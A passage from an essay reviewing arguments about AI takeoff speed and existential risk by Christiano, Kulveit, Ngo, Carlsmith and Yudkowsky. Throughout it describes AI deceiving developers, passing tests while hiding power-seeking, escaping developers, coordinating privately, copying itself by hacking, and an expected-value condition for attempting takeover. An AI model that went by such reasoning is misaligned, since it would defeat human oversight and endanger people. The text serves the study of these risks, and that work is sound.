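The final collapse in the second scenario may be sudden even if takeoff is gradual. AI could spread through the economy and the army over thirty years, and people could still lose control within a day. Neither scenario requires a discontinuity or a concentrated takeoff, so Christiano dropped both claims. He still called fast takeoff a key risk factor and said the problems are worse when progress is quick, but he was scared even if people had several years. If takeoff were fast enough, he expected something closer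 to the usual picture, with the same problems arising inside one AI laboratory instead of across the world.

The second scenario depends on many systems failing at once rather than on concentration. If they failed independently, the systems that still worked could help people contain the rest. The failing systems would not need the peacekeeping institutions that Hanson thought a group of AIs would require, because systems responding to the same crisis can turn on their owners without any agreement. They might fight one another afterwards, but that would not protect the humans caught up in the fighting.

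### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues developed Christiano's "whimper" scenario into a full argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state through a series of small improvements in AI, each of which somebody has a good reason to adopt. In their account, this could happen even if no AI rebels or plans to take power.

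They argue that these systems have served people partly because they needed people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers, so even a harsh government has some reason to keep its population healthy, educated and not too angry. People also exert direct control through votes and purchases. If AI does the work and provides the state's revenue, governments and companies lose much of their reason to look after people, and people's direct control weakens too. These losses reinforce one another. Companies that no longer employ people can use their wealth to lobby for laws that suit them, and AI-made culture can persuade voters that the change is welcome.

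The hopeful part of Bostrom's economic scenario depends on people keeping their property. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that people might lose it, because a state that no longer depends on its citizens has less need to respect what they own.

One reply is that people would have capable AI on their side. If every citizen had a loyal AI adviser, it could warn them of the danger and help them organise against it. How much this helps depends on competition. A company that keeps people in charge of important decisions may lose business to one that doesn't, even if the owners of both can see where this leads. Strong regulation could stop this, but governments that use it may worry about falling behind their rivals, as in Christiano's first scenario.

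*Gradual Disempowerment* needs none of the five takeoff claims, except that faster change would leave less time to adapt. But its conclusion differs slightly from that of the other arguments. People as a whole could lose control even if each AI system does exactly what its owner wants. The paper is therefore strong evidence that a person can argue for existential risk from AI without assuming a fast takeoff, but weaker evidence that the older argument from misalignment works without that assumption.

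### Ngo's four factors

The AI researcher Richard Ngo included both kinds of catastrophe in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020). Earlier in the series, he had argued that people might build AGIs that were more intelligent than them and had conflicting goals. He then pointed out that such AGIs wouldn't necessarily take over. A modern person sent back alone to the stone age would know far more than anyone there, but probably couldn't conquer the world.

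Ngo saw general arguments on both sides. Intelligence helps a group coordinate and invent technology, which is how humans came to dominate other species. If misaligned AGIs were much better at both than people and aligned AGIs together, they would probably gather more resources. On the other hand, taking over the world is very hard. People with power usually act when they see that they are losing it, and once the problem is concrete, they may find solutions that nobody can think of in advance.

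Ngo divided the most convincing disaster scenarios into two families. In the family he took from Christiano and Hanson, many AGIs gain influence through existing companies and institutions, and none of them seizes control of the world. In the one he took from Yudkowsky and Bostrom, a single AGI gains power through breakthroughs in something like biotechnology or hacking, largely apart from the wider economy. He thought it very likely that some future technology would give a decisive strategic advantage if only one actor had it. The second family's plausibility therefore depends mainly on whether AI develops quickly enough for one AGI to get such a technology before anyone else.

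He listed four factors that affect whether people could stay in control of AGIs that weren't fully aligned: the speed of AI development, transparency, constrained deployment and human coordination. Speed interacts with each of the other three.

Transparency means that people can understand and predict what a system is thinking. Researchers can read every connection in a neural network, which neuroscientists can't do with a brain. But neuroscientists can study the same kind of brain for decades, while a new AI design may make earlier work obsolete. Gradual progress also helps by giving researchers a series of weaker systems to watch. If AIs slightly less intelligent than people keep trying to deceive their supervisors, cleverer ones probably will too. But Ngo noted that any AI able to think of treachery might also realise that it wouldn't work yet, in which case none of the weaker systems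 would show any sign of it.

Developers could run an AGI on secure computers and let it do nothing except answer questions, which would keep it in something like the position of the modern person in the stone age. Ngo doubted that competing developers would keep to such limits, and thought it more likely that almost everyone would have an AGI assistant on their phone. Copies of a trained system are also cheap to run, and a misaligned superintelligence with internet access could make thousands of copies of itself on computers it bought or hacked.

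Speed matters most clearly for coordination. Ngo noted that governments had failed to coordinate well enough to prevent global warming, even though it is well documented and gets worse slowly. He thought agreement on AI would be much easier if systems passed human ability over decades rather than over weeks or months, especially if weaker systems misbehaved in obviously alarming ways. But he also thought coordination gets harder as more companies and governments become involved. A long takeoff may allow more time for negotiation, but it also gives more of them time to catch up, which may increase the number of parties that have to agree.

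One reader objected to the essay's depiction of humans on one side and AIs on the other. The reader argued that people would probably recruit AGIs for their conflicts with other people, and would hurry to deploy them and remove constraints to gain an edge. If so, the problem Ngo describes would be worse, because people would be working against each other as well as failing to cooperate.

Takeoff speed matters more in one of Ngo's two families of scenarios than in the other. A single AGI can take over only if it advances faster than everyone else, but many AGIs can gain influence over a long period. His overall conclusion doesn't require a fast takeoff, though it is less likely without one. He therefore treats speed as a factor that affects the probability rather than as a necessary premise, and he treats concentration the same way.

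### What one AGI can build next

Ngo measured the takeoff period much as Bostrom did, from human-level intelligence to superintelligence, and saw some evidence that it would be short. AlphaGo, AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, which play Go, StarCraft II and Dota 2, each took a long time to develop and then rapidly went from top amateur level to well above the best humans. But games give a system a clear score and unlimited practice. A reader commented that the largest advances in AI had come where developers could simulate the task or gather vast amounts of data, and expected slower progress elsewhere.

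Ngo thought the most important question in the long run was what happens when AGIs do nearly all AI research. If an AGI's intelligence increases by δ, does the intelligence of the best successor it can develop increase by more or less than δ?

In both cases below, an AGI with an intelligence of 100 can build one of 110. In the first, each extra point of intelligence in the builder adds 1.5 points to its best successor. The AGI at 110 is 10 points better than the first one, so its best successor is 15 points better still, at 125, and so on. In the second, each extra point adds only 0.8.

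| Generation | Each point adds 1.5 | Each point adds 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 125 | 118 |
| 3 | 147.5 | 124.4 |
| 5 | 231.9 | 133.6 |
| 10 | 1,233 | 144.6 |

In the first case, the gains grow by half with each generation. In the second, they shrink by a fifth, and intelligence never gets past 150. If each point gained in one generation added exactly one point in the next, every generation would gain 10.

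The condition does not specify how long a generation takes. If each new AGI in the first case took twice as long to build as the one before, progress per year would slow down even though the gains were getting larger. Whether the gains grow also depends on the scale used to measure intelligence. Four successive AGIs might score 1, 2, 4 and 8 on some test, with each gain double the last. A researcher who counted doublings would score the same AGIs 0, 1, 2 and 3, making each gain equal. The condition is a clear way to think about feedback, but using it to forecast a takeoff requires a meaningful unit of intelligence and an estimate of the time between generations.

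Ngo thought the gains would grow, relying on an argument of Yudkowsky's. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so each large gain in intelligence apparently didn't require exponentially more evolutionary effort. Yudkowsky combined this with his older point that an AI, unlike a human scientist, could improve the mind it works with. Ngo considered this a strong argument that progress would eventually become much faster. However, the evolutionary comparison is weaker evidence about research than about evolution, because a scientific field might use up its easy ideas, while natural selection has no such supply to exhaust.

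Ngo was much less confident about when the acceleration would come. He thought the feedback might make little difference until AGIs were already superintelligent, by which time the takeoff period would be over and could have been slow. Bostrom put the crossover, the point at which an AI contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does, between human level and superintelligence. Ngo suggested that it could come later.

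Ngo also reported three arguments against a discontinuous jump that comes before AI has transformed the world:

- Many competing researchers are trying to build general abilities into AI and will get better at it gradually, so they are unlikely to leave an easy and very powerful improvement lying around.
- The supply of computing power, which some people consider the main driver of progress, grows fairly continuously.
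- Continuous progress has been much more common than discontinuous progress in the history of technology. Chess programs, for example, improved steadily for decades.

The evidence from chess is compatible with the evidence from AlphaGo because it covers a whole field over decades rather than a late stage in one system's development. A field can improve steadily while a single well-funded project passes through the range of human ability in months.

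On the third argument, AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* reached a similar conclusion. The group measured discontinuities in years of progress at the earlier rate, so an invention that adds 30 points to something that had been rising by one point a year is a 30-year discontinuity. The group said that large discontinuities are extremely rare across all technologies and that no argument it had seen gave good reason to expect one from AI, but it left the question open because many thoughtful people disagreed.

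Ngo himself pointed out that all three arguments are compatible with continuous, accelerating progress. They count against discontinuity but give little reason to expect a long takeoff.

### Whether Ngo changed his mind

Soon afterwards Ngo's view shifted slightly towards a very fast takeoff. In his November 2020 essay *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, he found Christiano's reply to the comparison between humans and chimpanzees plausible but far from fully convincing.

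Ngo gave rough probabilities for the reply's two claims. He put 50 percent on the claim that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, which would mean that evolution had not produced an easy improvement. He put only 30 percent on the claim that AI researchers would continually pursue every simple and powerful improvement.

He doubted the first claim because culture may be of little use to an animal until its other abilities are good enough. He cited experiments suggesting that culture becomes rapidly more useful as animals copy one another more accurately. If each attempt to copy a skill has a 90 percent chance of success, the skill is copied about ten times on average before someone gets it wrong. At 95 percent, it is copied about twenty times. A small improvement in memory or attention could therefore produce a large increase in accumulated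 knowledge, even if evolution had missed nothing. Something similar might happen with AI.

On the second claim, he observed that researchers also overlook ideas. AI researchers dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about the limits of such networks. An overlooked idea may matter more in AI than in other technologies because computing power keeps growing. If an idea works better with more computing power, finding it ten years late means applying it on far more powerful machines, so the jump in capability is bigger. If computing power can substitute for ideas, its growth makes progress smoother. Ngo was very uncertain which was right, but he thought AI had probably moved from the second situation towards the first.

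Ngo added that engineers can't always select for the abilities they want. They might train an AI on whatever is easy to measure and hope that general intelligence follows, as he thought had happened with the language model GPT-3. Engineers would then be in a position closer to evolution's than Christiano supposed. This is a good objection to the claim that usefulness must rise smoothly. But people can fill in for whatever an AI lacks, as Ngo acknowledged, and so get value from it before it can do a whole job.

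Ngo called his change of view small and expected settling the question to make relatively little difference to safety work. Christiano's continuous takeoff was already much faster than most people expected. Ngo would have preferred to class both Christiano's and Yudkowsky's views as "fast takeoff" and compare them with Hanson's view that AGI would merely move the world onto a steeper exponential curve.

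Ngo discussed takeoff with Yudkowsky again in 2021, but his next major statement of the case for risk, *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, focused on what an AGI would learn if developers trained it much as they train current models. He posted the first version in August 2022 and a major rewrite in January 2023, and Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann became his co-authors. The paper argues that such an AGI could learn to deceive people because deception earns higher reward, and that it could acquire goals that carry over to situations unlike its training. It could then seek power to achieve those goals. None of these steps depends on how long a takeoff lasts, although a longer one would give people more time to notice the deception.

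## Carlsmith's case that assumes no takeoff scenario

Carlsmith thought Ngo's was probably the earlier analysis of AI risk closest to his own. Ngo had listed factors that make it harder or easier for people to stay in control. Carlsmith instead wrote out a complete argument for catastrophe and gave each premise a probability, so readers can check where takeoff speed enters the argument.

### The six premises

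The argument concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. They also understand, with reasonable accuracy, what gaining power over people would allow them to do. Carlsmith calls these APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". He argues that by 2070:

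1. It will become possible and affordable to build APS systems.
2. People will have strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that would never seek power in unintended ways once deployed than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed APS systems will seek power in unintended ways and do great damage, say more than $1 trillion in total.
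5. This power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers almost all of humanity.
6. That will be an existential catastrophe.

Each premise after the first assumes that the earlier ones are true. None of them mentions takeoff, and 2070 is only a deadline. All six could come true whether AI improved steadily for forty years or improved slowly until 2069 and then enormously within a week.

The premises also require a less capable AI than Bostrom's argument does. Bostrom's takeoff ends with a machine vastly more capable than all of humanity, whereas an APS system can be mediocre at most things. One that was very good at hacking into computers and copying itself could spread widely, and one that was very good at biology could design a virus. A catastrophe could therefore happen before any machine had completed the takeoff Bostrom describes.

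Carlsmith discusses takeoff only when he asks whether people could stop AI systems that had started to seek power. He assumes none of the five claims and rejects the view that existential risk requires some combination of them. He writes that they "can make an important difference", but that "serious risks can arise without them, too".

### Why anyone would deploy a dangerous system

Without a sudden leap in capability, misaligned AI would have to become powerful some other way. Carlsmith thought the main risk was that people would give it power because it was useful.

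This seems unlikely at first. If developers couldn't stop cleaning robots from killing cats, few of the robots would be put to use, so few cats would die. Failures are also expensive. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX had direct costs of about $20 billion. Carlsmith therefore worried less about systems that obviously misbehave than about systems that perform well in every test but would still seek power in some untested situation.

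He compared them to chimpanzees genetically engineered to be cleverer than humans. Scientists keep the chimpanzees in a laboratory and reward them with food for solving problems. The chimpanzees don't care about people, but with the right rewards they will design vaccines, plan election campaigns and invent weapons. In a pandemic, it would be very hard to leave them idle. Politicians who refused their help would lose to politicians who accepted it. As more people used them for more purposes, the chimpanzees would get more chances to take something for themselves.

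Deception makes testing less reliable, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn. Carlsmith cites a primitive case from simulated evolution. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to limit how fast his digital organisms replicated, so he measured each new mutant in an isolated test environment and deleted any that replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop replicating there. When Ofria randomised the test's inputs, they evolved to speed up only some of the time, so a proportion slipped through. The case is good evidence that selecting for test results can produce behaviour that appears only in tests, but because the organisms could not plan, it provides little evidence about how often an AI would deceive people deliberately.

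The number of developers matters too. Suppose each developer has an independent 5 percent chance of deploying a dangerous system. The chance that at least one does so is 23 percent with five developers and 64 percent with twenty. In reality the chances would not be independent, because if one developer found alignment easy, most of the others probably would too. But Carlsmith expected developers to differ in how cautious they were, and the least cautious might advance fastest because they spent the least time on safety. Their rivals would then have to take more risks or fall behind.

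He did not think such a race was inevitable. Drug companies also profit from being first, but regulation and legal liability have kept them from racing to cut safety. Whether AI ends up like medicine or like fossil fuels depends on institutions. A slow takeoff would give governments more time to build them, but competitive pressure can also last for decades.

### One AI or many

Carlsmith defined the danger as the permanent disempowerment of humanity, whether by one AI or by many. He pointed out that chimpanzees are powerless compared with people even though no single person or institution rules the world. He thought humans would be in a tenuous position after any kind of takeoff if nearly all of the most capable APS systems were seeking power in misaligned ways and those systems drove and controlled most scientific, technological and economic growth.

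Unlike Bostrom's argument, Carlsmith's doesn't require one AI to get far ahead, but it does require misalignment to be common. One misaligned AI is enough for Bostrom's catastrophe, but in a world of many comparable AIs, most of the best ones would have to be misaligned. Otherwise, people could use the aligned ones to hold back the rest. Carlsmith argues that misalignment might be that common because every developer could face the same unsolved technical problem, and because a safe design that costs more or performs worse would lose customers to a risky one.

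Carlsmith also warned against assuming that an AI seeking power will get it. It might need money, computing power, factories or human workers. A plant that makes advanced chips costs billions of dollars and is hard to hide. The AI would face better defences than those of 2021, some run by other AIs, and perhaps competition from misaligned systems with different goals.

### Why warning shots may not be enough

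If progress is gradual, people should get some warning. Carlsmith quotes the researcher Ben Garfinkel, who argued in 2020 that if misalignment is a real problem, people will notice it well before it becomes catastrophic and will presumably stop building systems that keep failing in the same horrible way.

Carlsmith partly agreed. He expected a good number of warning shots, because weak systems are easier to correct and more likely to misjudge what they can get away with. He also thought early warning shots would be especially valuable because they would leave more time to respond. But he gave three reasons why warning shots might not prevent a catastrophe, even in a gradual takeoff.

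People can notice a problem without being able to solve it. A developer who catches a system lying might train it by penalising every lie the developer detects. The system might learn to stop lying, or it might learn to tell only lies the developer won't detect, and it would look equally honest afterwards in either case. The training would even give it information about which lies go undetected.

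Warning shots may also become rarer as AI improves, even if it becomes no safer, because a more capable system can better predict which attempts at gaining power will fail. People might conclude that they had fixed the problem, or that the earlier systems had misbehaved only because they were stupid. Like Ngo, Carlsmith thought that weaker systems might never misbehave openly, or might do so only briefly. An AI may need much the same understanding to see why power would be useful as to see why it shouldn't get caught. If so, capability could rise smoothly for thirty years with only a brief period of warnings, or none. Of the three reasons, this one matters most to the debate about takeoff, because it means people might not learn gradually even if AI progresses gradually. Its strength depends on how close together AI develops the two kinds of understanding, which Carlsmith did not claim to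 know.

Finally, some people may go ahead despite the warnings, because they think the risk is small or accept it for money or military advantage. Carlsmith compared this with climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, the highest levels of government began to pay attention in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus started to form in the 1980s, but emissions were still a serious problem when he wrote. He admitted that the comparison is imperfect, because the harm from AI might be quicker and easier to trace to its cause.

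His own counterexamples are fairly strong. Nuclear accidents led the United States and other countries to build far fewer nuclear power stations, perhaps fewer than they should have. Fewer countries have nuclear weapons than he would have predicted in 1950, and scientists have largely stayed away from human cloning. These cases suggest that people respond much more forcefully to a frightening event than to slowly accumulating evidence. A takeoff with a few dramatic but survivable accidents might therefore be safer than one that appeared to go well.

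### How takeoff speed affects the probability

Carlsmith gave each premise a credence (a subjective probability), assuming the earlier premises were true. The last column below shows the running product of these credences.

| Premise | Credence | This premise and all earlier ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible | 65% | 65% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Aligned systems are much harder to build | 40% | 20.8% |
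| 4. Power-seeking does great damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. It disempowers humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Takeoff speed enters most clearly at premise 5, which goes from a trillion dollars of damage to the end of human control. These are far apart, since a trillion dollars is the damage of about six Hurricane Katrinas. Carlsmith wrote that, "especially in slower take-off scenarios", he did not consider it a foregone conclusion that one would lead to the other.

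Elsewhere he called very rapid progress a key way that efforts to correct misaligned AI could fail. It would leave people less time to learn from failures and cause more general upheaval. It could also turn a short lead into a large advantage. For example, a six-month lead makes a developer's systems 19 percent more capable than its nearest rival's if capability doubles every two years, but 64 times as capable if it doubles every month.

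A hypothetical example illustrates the size of the effect. Suppose that premise 5 has a probability of 20 percent in a slow takeoff and 60 percent in a fast one, and that Carlsmith's other credences stay the same. The probability of catastrophe is then about 2.6 percent if takeoff is slow and 7.7 percent if it is fast. Someone who thought the two equally likely would put premise 5 at 40 percent, as Carlsmith did.

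Carlsmith's premises therefore assume no particular takeoff speed, but the probabilities he assigns them still depend on it. His single figure for premise 5, 40 percent, has to average over takeoffs of different speeds. He called the plausibility of very rapid progress "a very open question" and gave no probability for it, so readers can't tell how much of the 40 percent comes from the possibility of a fast takeoff.

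Speed probably affects premise 4 as well. One of his reasons for thinking premise 4 might be false was that people would see warning shots and respond to them, which takes time. Again as an illustration, if premise 4 were 50 percent likely in a slow takeoff and 80 percent likely in a fast one, and premise 5 varied as before, the totals would be 2.0 and 9.5 percent.

Carlsmith's argument does not require fast takeoff or concentrated progress, though either could increase the risk. Concentration could give one AI a large advantage, making it easier for that AI to defeat its opponents. An intelligence explosion or recursive self-improvement would matter mainly because it could cause fast or concentrated progress. A discontinuity could leave people less prepared, but no premise depends on one.

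The totals are too imprecise to rely on heavily. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for all the premises, the result ranged from about 1 percent to about 40 percent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note that his overall estimate had risen above 10 percent, but he did not say in it which premises he had changed his mind about. If he had changed only premise 5, its probability would have had to rise from 40 percent to at least 78 percent.

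Using many premises also tends to make the final estimate too low, because people hesitate to call any single premise nearly certain. Carlsmith tried a version with only three premises, to which he assigned probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. He admitted this was a weak check, since he was already used to thinking in terms of six premises. He also described 5 percent as a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if some of the premises were false.

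### Four ways for AIs to gain the upper hand

Carlsmith's later essays examine two things that the 2021 report treats briefly: how many AIs a takeover would require, and when an AI would choose to attempt one. The first is the subject of *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024). A "first critical try" is Yudkowsky's term for the first operation of an AI so capable that a failure of alignment would kill everyone. Carlsmith ties the idea to the first time that AIs have a decisive strategic advantage over humanity, and he distinguishes four kinds:

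- Unilateral: one AI could take over without help from any other.
- Coordination: a group of AIs could take over together, and they are able to coordinate.
- Short-term correlation: people would lose control if a group of AIs all sought power within a short period, even without coordinating.
- Long-term correlation: the same would happen even if their attempts were spread over a long period.

In Bostrom's scenario, a single AI gains power unilaterally. Carlsmith thought people might be able to prevent this, and should try to, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist any one AI. Fast takeoff matters a great deal here. He said certain intelligence explosions are so frightening because a single AI might gain power faster than everyone else could respond.

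A coordination advantage is harder to prevent. People may need a superintelligent defender to stop a superintelligent hacker, and may be able to supervise an AI they can't understand only by using another such AI. As people rely more on AIs to restrain one another, those AIs gain more power as a group. This is a concrete version of the possibility that Yudkowsky raised against Hanson in 2008. But the AIs must also be able to reach an agreement, which may require private communication. Carlsmith thought that people might prevent such communication between AIs that were only somewhat superhuman, but doubted that this would work with much more capable ones.

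AIs that can't communicate could still act at the same time. A war might give all of them a better chance of success, or one AI's attempt might prompt others to join in, much as failures spread in Christiano's second scenario. The time between attempts then matters. If one AI escapes from its developers, people may have dealt with it before a second escapes six months later, but probably not if the second escapes within two days. The time between escapes is different from takeoff speed, since a cluster of escapes could follow decades of gradual progress.

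### When takeover is not easy

A month later, Carlsmith asked why an AI would try to take over at all. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), he argued that the classic case, as Bostrom and Yudkowsky make it, depends heavily on the assumption that some AIs will be able to take over the world very easily, with a very high chance of success and by many routes.

If takeover is that easy, the AI's exact motives hardly matter. Bostrom imagined an AI whose only task was to make at least one paperclip, and which took over the world to keep checking that the paperclip existed. This plan makes sense only if takeover involves almost no effort or risk. If there were even a 1 percent chance that a failed attempt would end with people shutting down the AI and destroying the paperclip, the AI would do better not to try.

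A simple calculation shows what changes when success is uncertain. Let S be the value that an AI places on a successful takeover, F the value of a failed attempt and B the value of its best peaceful alternative. If p is the chance of success, a rational AI attempts a takeover only when

pS + (1 − p)F > B

Suppose the AI values a successful rebellion (S) at 100 and a failed one (F) at 0. If it can get 90 by cooperating, it will rebel only if its chance of success is above 90 percent, but if it can get only 5, it will rebel if that chance is above 5 percent. The framework also allows for inhibitions, such as a strong aversion to lying. An AI with many routes to power can probably find one that avoids what it is reluctant to do, but an AI that is averse to lying and could succeed only by lying might not try.

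One reader of *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* argued that B would be close to zero, because a misaligned AI would value almost nothing that people could offer it. Another thought that AIs would usually prefer to earn money lawfully and trade, since wars are wasteful and risky, and that any future war would be between mixed alliances of humans and AIs. A third replied that AIs could also gain control by legal means, such as persuasion. The first objection is the most serious for Carlsmith's approach, because whether an AI wants anything short of total control depends on its training, and general reasoning about rational agents can't settle that.

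Carlsmith wrote that his own 2021 report was "somewhat guilty" of moving too quickly from an AI's having goals to its seeking power. The report does consider how people might change an AI's incentives, so the fault is one of emphasis. Takeoff speed also matters in the framework because it affects how long people have AIs that are very useful but not strong enough to rebel with much hope of success. That period may last many years in a gradual takeoff, but might last only a few days in a very fast one. Carlsmith thought that such systems could help with alignment research and computer security before more powerful ones arrived.

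### Time as the thing to protect

Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, has since begun a series of essays on how to solve the alignment problem. The first, *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, focuses on "full-blown superintelligences", which are far more powerful than the systems his 2021 argument requires.

Carlsmith argues in the tenth essay, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), that people need enough time at each stage of AI development to make sure that the next stage won't destroy them. AIs that do alignment research can shorten the time needed, but they can't eliminate it. On this view, whether a takeoff is too fast depends on how long the necessary safety work takes. Ten years would be too short if that work took twenty, and one year could be enough if AIs did it in six months.

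He therefore treats the pace of progress as partly a matter of choice. He gives an example, with invented numbers, in which your country and another are racing to build superintelligence. The chance of extinction is 50 percent if your country builds it first, 60 percent if the other does, and 10 percent if both hold back. If the other country is rushing, you have good reason to rush too. If it is holding back, rushing raises the chance of extinction from 10 percent to 50, and winning may well not be worth that risk. Both countries can then hold back without either wanting to rush, as long as each expects the other to hold back. This reasoning fails if one government doesn't believe in the danger, which Carlsmith acknowledges could easily happen.

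Carlsmith worried that international limits meant to slow AI development could concentrate control over AI in very few hands or give an advantage to authoritarian governments. They could also create an overhang, making progress after a pause faster than it would otherwise have been and leaving people less time to adapt to each new system.

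## Sudden capability gains in Yudkowsky's 2022 list

Carlsmith left open how quickly AI would improve, but Yudkowsky had long expected a sudden change. In his 2008 debate with Hanson about takeoff, he thought the cause would be an AI rewriting its own code. He argued that this process would either fizzle out or explode, because gradual growth would need returns to diminish at almost exactly the right rate. Gradual growth is possible across a wider range of rates than he suggested. In Bostrom's later growth equation, if recalcitrance (the difficulty of making the system more intelligent) rises as any power of intelligence, growth continues without ever becoming exponential.

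In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky asked more broadly how much additional thinking better minds provide when people or AIs put a certain amount of thinking into building them. He called this the return on cognitive reinvestment. Reinvestment includes building faster chips and bigger computers as well as better algorithms, so it doesn't require an AI to edit its own code. He wanted each side in the debate to write down its return curves and use history, including the evolution of humans and the progress of chess programs, to rule some of them out. When he argued with Christiano about takeoff in 2021, he described his own method as using historical cases to put a lower bound on the curve.

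### Where speed enters the list

*AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) has 43 numbered points. In most of them, Yudkowsky argues that nobody knows how to align a very capable AI, or that the people trying are not making progress. Only a few depend on how quickly AI improves or on whether it improves itself.

In point 1, Yudkowsky denies that events will naturally happen slowly enough for people to react. His example is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that surpassed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. AlphaZero is good evidence that AI needn't stop at the human level, but weaker evidence about speed, because few real tasks allow as much practice as a game does. *The Problem*, a later essay, gives another reason to doubt that AI will stay near the level of the best human scientists for long. Developers can sometimes give an AI ten times as much computing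 power just by connecting ten times as many chips.

In point 2, Yudkowsky claims that a sufficiently capable AI could gain overwhelming power without relying on human infrastructure. He repeats the protein scenario that Bostrom had borrowed from him, and adds that the resulting machines might spread through the atmosphere and kill everyone within the same second. By bootstrapping, he means here that the AI uses simple technology to make better technology, which doesn't require it to become smarter. The attack would be sudden, but it could follow decades of gradual progress in AI.

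Points 4 to 7 are about competition. Yudkowsky guesses that two years after the leading developer is able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. A careful leader therefore can't make the world safe just by holding back. It has to use its AI for a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. His example, which he doesn't recommend, is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that run most AI. He thinks that any AI powerful enough to do this would also be powerful enough to kill everyone if it were misaligned.

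Concentration therefore plays a different role here than in Bostrom's argument, where the danger is that one project gets too far ahead for anyone to stop it. In these points, part of the danger is that others catch up with the leader, since a cautious leader could otherwise take as long as it needed. The pivotal act still assumes a lead of some months or years, so people who expect many developers to advance together often reject it as a plan. They would rather help the safer projects stay ahead and catch failures early.

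Yudkowsky doesn't think a world with many AIs would be safe either, so in his view a catastrophe doesn't require one AI to beat the rest. In point 34, he imagines 20 superintelligences with different goals and expects them to cooperate with one another but not with people. He had made this argument to Hanson before, but here he adds that superintelligences might be able to check one another's code and so make reliable agreements, which humans couldn't join.

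### The first critical try

Yudkowsky thinks most of the danger comes from having to get alignment right on the first critical try. People can learn from mistakes with weaker systems, but nobody would survive to learn from a mistake with an AI capable enough to kill everyone. He thinks people would find out what works within a hundred years if they had unlimited retries.

In point 3, he gives five examples of an AI that would be capable enough:

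- It can build nanotechnology, and people have told it to.
- It can design nanotechnology, get onto the internet without permission and pay someone to put the ingredients together.
- It can get onto the internet and build something smarter than itself on computers it hacks.
- It can manipulate people as if they were machines, and it has some way of communicating with them.
- It can improve itself until it is able to manipulate people or pay someone to assemble nanotechnology.

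Only two of these involve an AI that improves itself or builds a smarter one. The others require an AI that is already very capable, regardless of how its developers made it.

A first critical try doesn't logically require any of the five takeoff claims. If AI became 1 percent more capable every month for thirty years, then in some month an AI would be able to kill everyone for the first time, even though the previous month's AI was almost as capable. But because the two systems would be so similar, developers might expect whatever worked on the earlier one to work on the later one. Critics therefore dispute whether having only "one try" tacitly assumes a discontinuity.

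Yudkowsky answers that an AI's situation can change sharply even if its abilities don't. In point 14, he says that an AI first seriously considers killing and replacing its programmers when it expects to succeed. Developers can train a weaker AI in an imitation of that situation, but he expects this to produce only superficial changes that would fail in a superintelligence. As with Bostrom's treacherous turn, developers would find out whether the training had worked only when a failure would be fatal.

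He also doubts that weaker systems would reveal most of the other problems. He expects that at some stage an AI will deliberately look more aligned than it is. With no other information about when each problem appears, he guesses in point 13 that this one comes about halfway through the sequence of problems. If there are twenty in all, about ten will appear only after AIs have begun to deceive their developers. If deception came late in the sequence instead, developers would see most of the problems while their tests still worked.

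Yudkowsky himself comes close to removing fast takeoff from the argument. He separates two difficulties: people have limited time to solve alignment, and they must succeed on their first try with a fully powerful AI. In point 4, he says that either difficulty alone would be a terrible threat to humanity, so he would still be very worried if people had unlimited time but only one try. By the removal test, speed is therefore less central to his argument. More time would let people study more systems just below the dangerous level, but he doesn't expect that to be enough.

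### A sharp gain without self-modification

Speed matters most in point 15, where Yudkowsky says that fast capability gains "seem likely" and may break at once many of the conditions that alignment depends on. Suppose an AI has ten safeguards, each of which fails at a different level of capability and takes developers a month to repair. If the AI passes through all ten levels in two years, developers have a little over two months for each repair. If it takes a week, every safeguard fails before they have repaired the first. A fast gain can therefore turn a series of manageable problems into a disaster.

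His evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favours genes that leave more copies of themselves, and for most of human history people who wanted food and sex tended to have more children. But they did not want copies of their genes as such, so once they had reliable contraception they could have sex without having children. Yudkowsky compares natural selection to the training of an AI, and the human desires it produced to the goals an AI learns.

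Yudkowsky describes a human "takeoff" of about 50,000 years, with farming beginning roughly 40,000 years into it. Human behaviour diverged from evolution's "goal" near the end of that period, long after farming began, when people invented a great deal of technology very quickly. If this burst lasted 200 years, it took up 0.4 percent of the period and about eight human generations, which gave natural selection hardly any time to respond. An AI might similarly seem aligned through most of its development and stop being aligned just before it became dangerous.

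People achieved this by accumulating knowledge and passing it on, not by redesigning their brains, and inventions such as writing and science helped them accumulate more. The analogy therefore supports a sharp gain in capability without recursive self-improvement in the strict sense. *Summary of “AGI Ruin”*, a reader's condensed version of the list, explains point 15 by describing a recursively self-improving AI whose intelligence grows explosively. A sudden gain could happen that way, but Yudkowsky doesn't mention self-improvement in point 15, and his example doesn't involve it.

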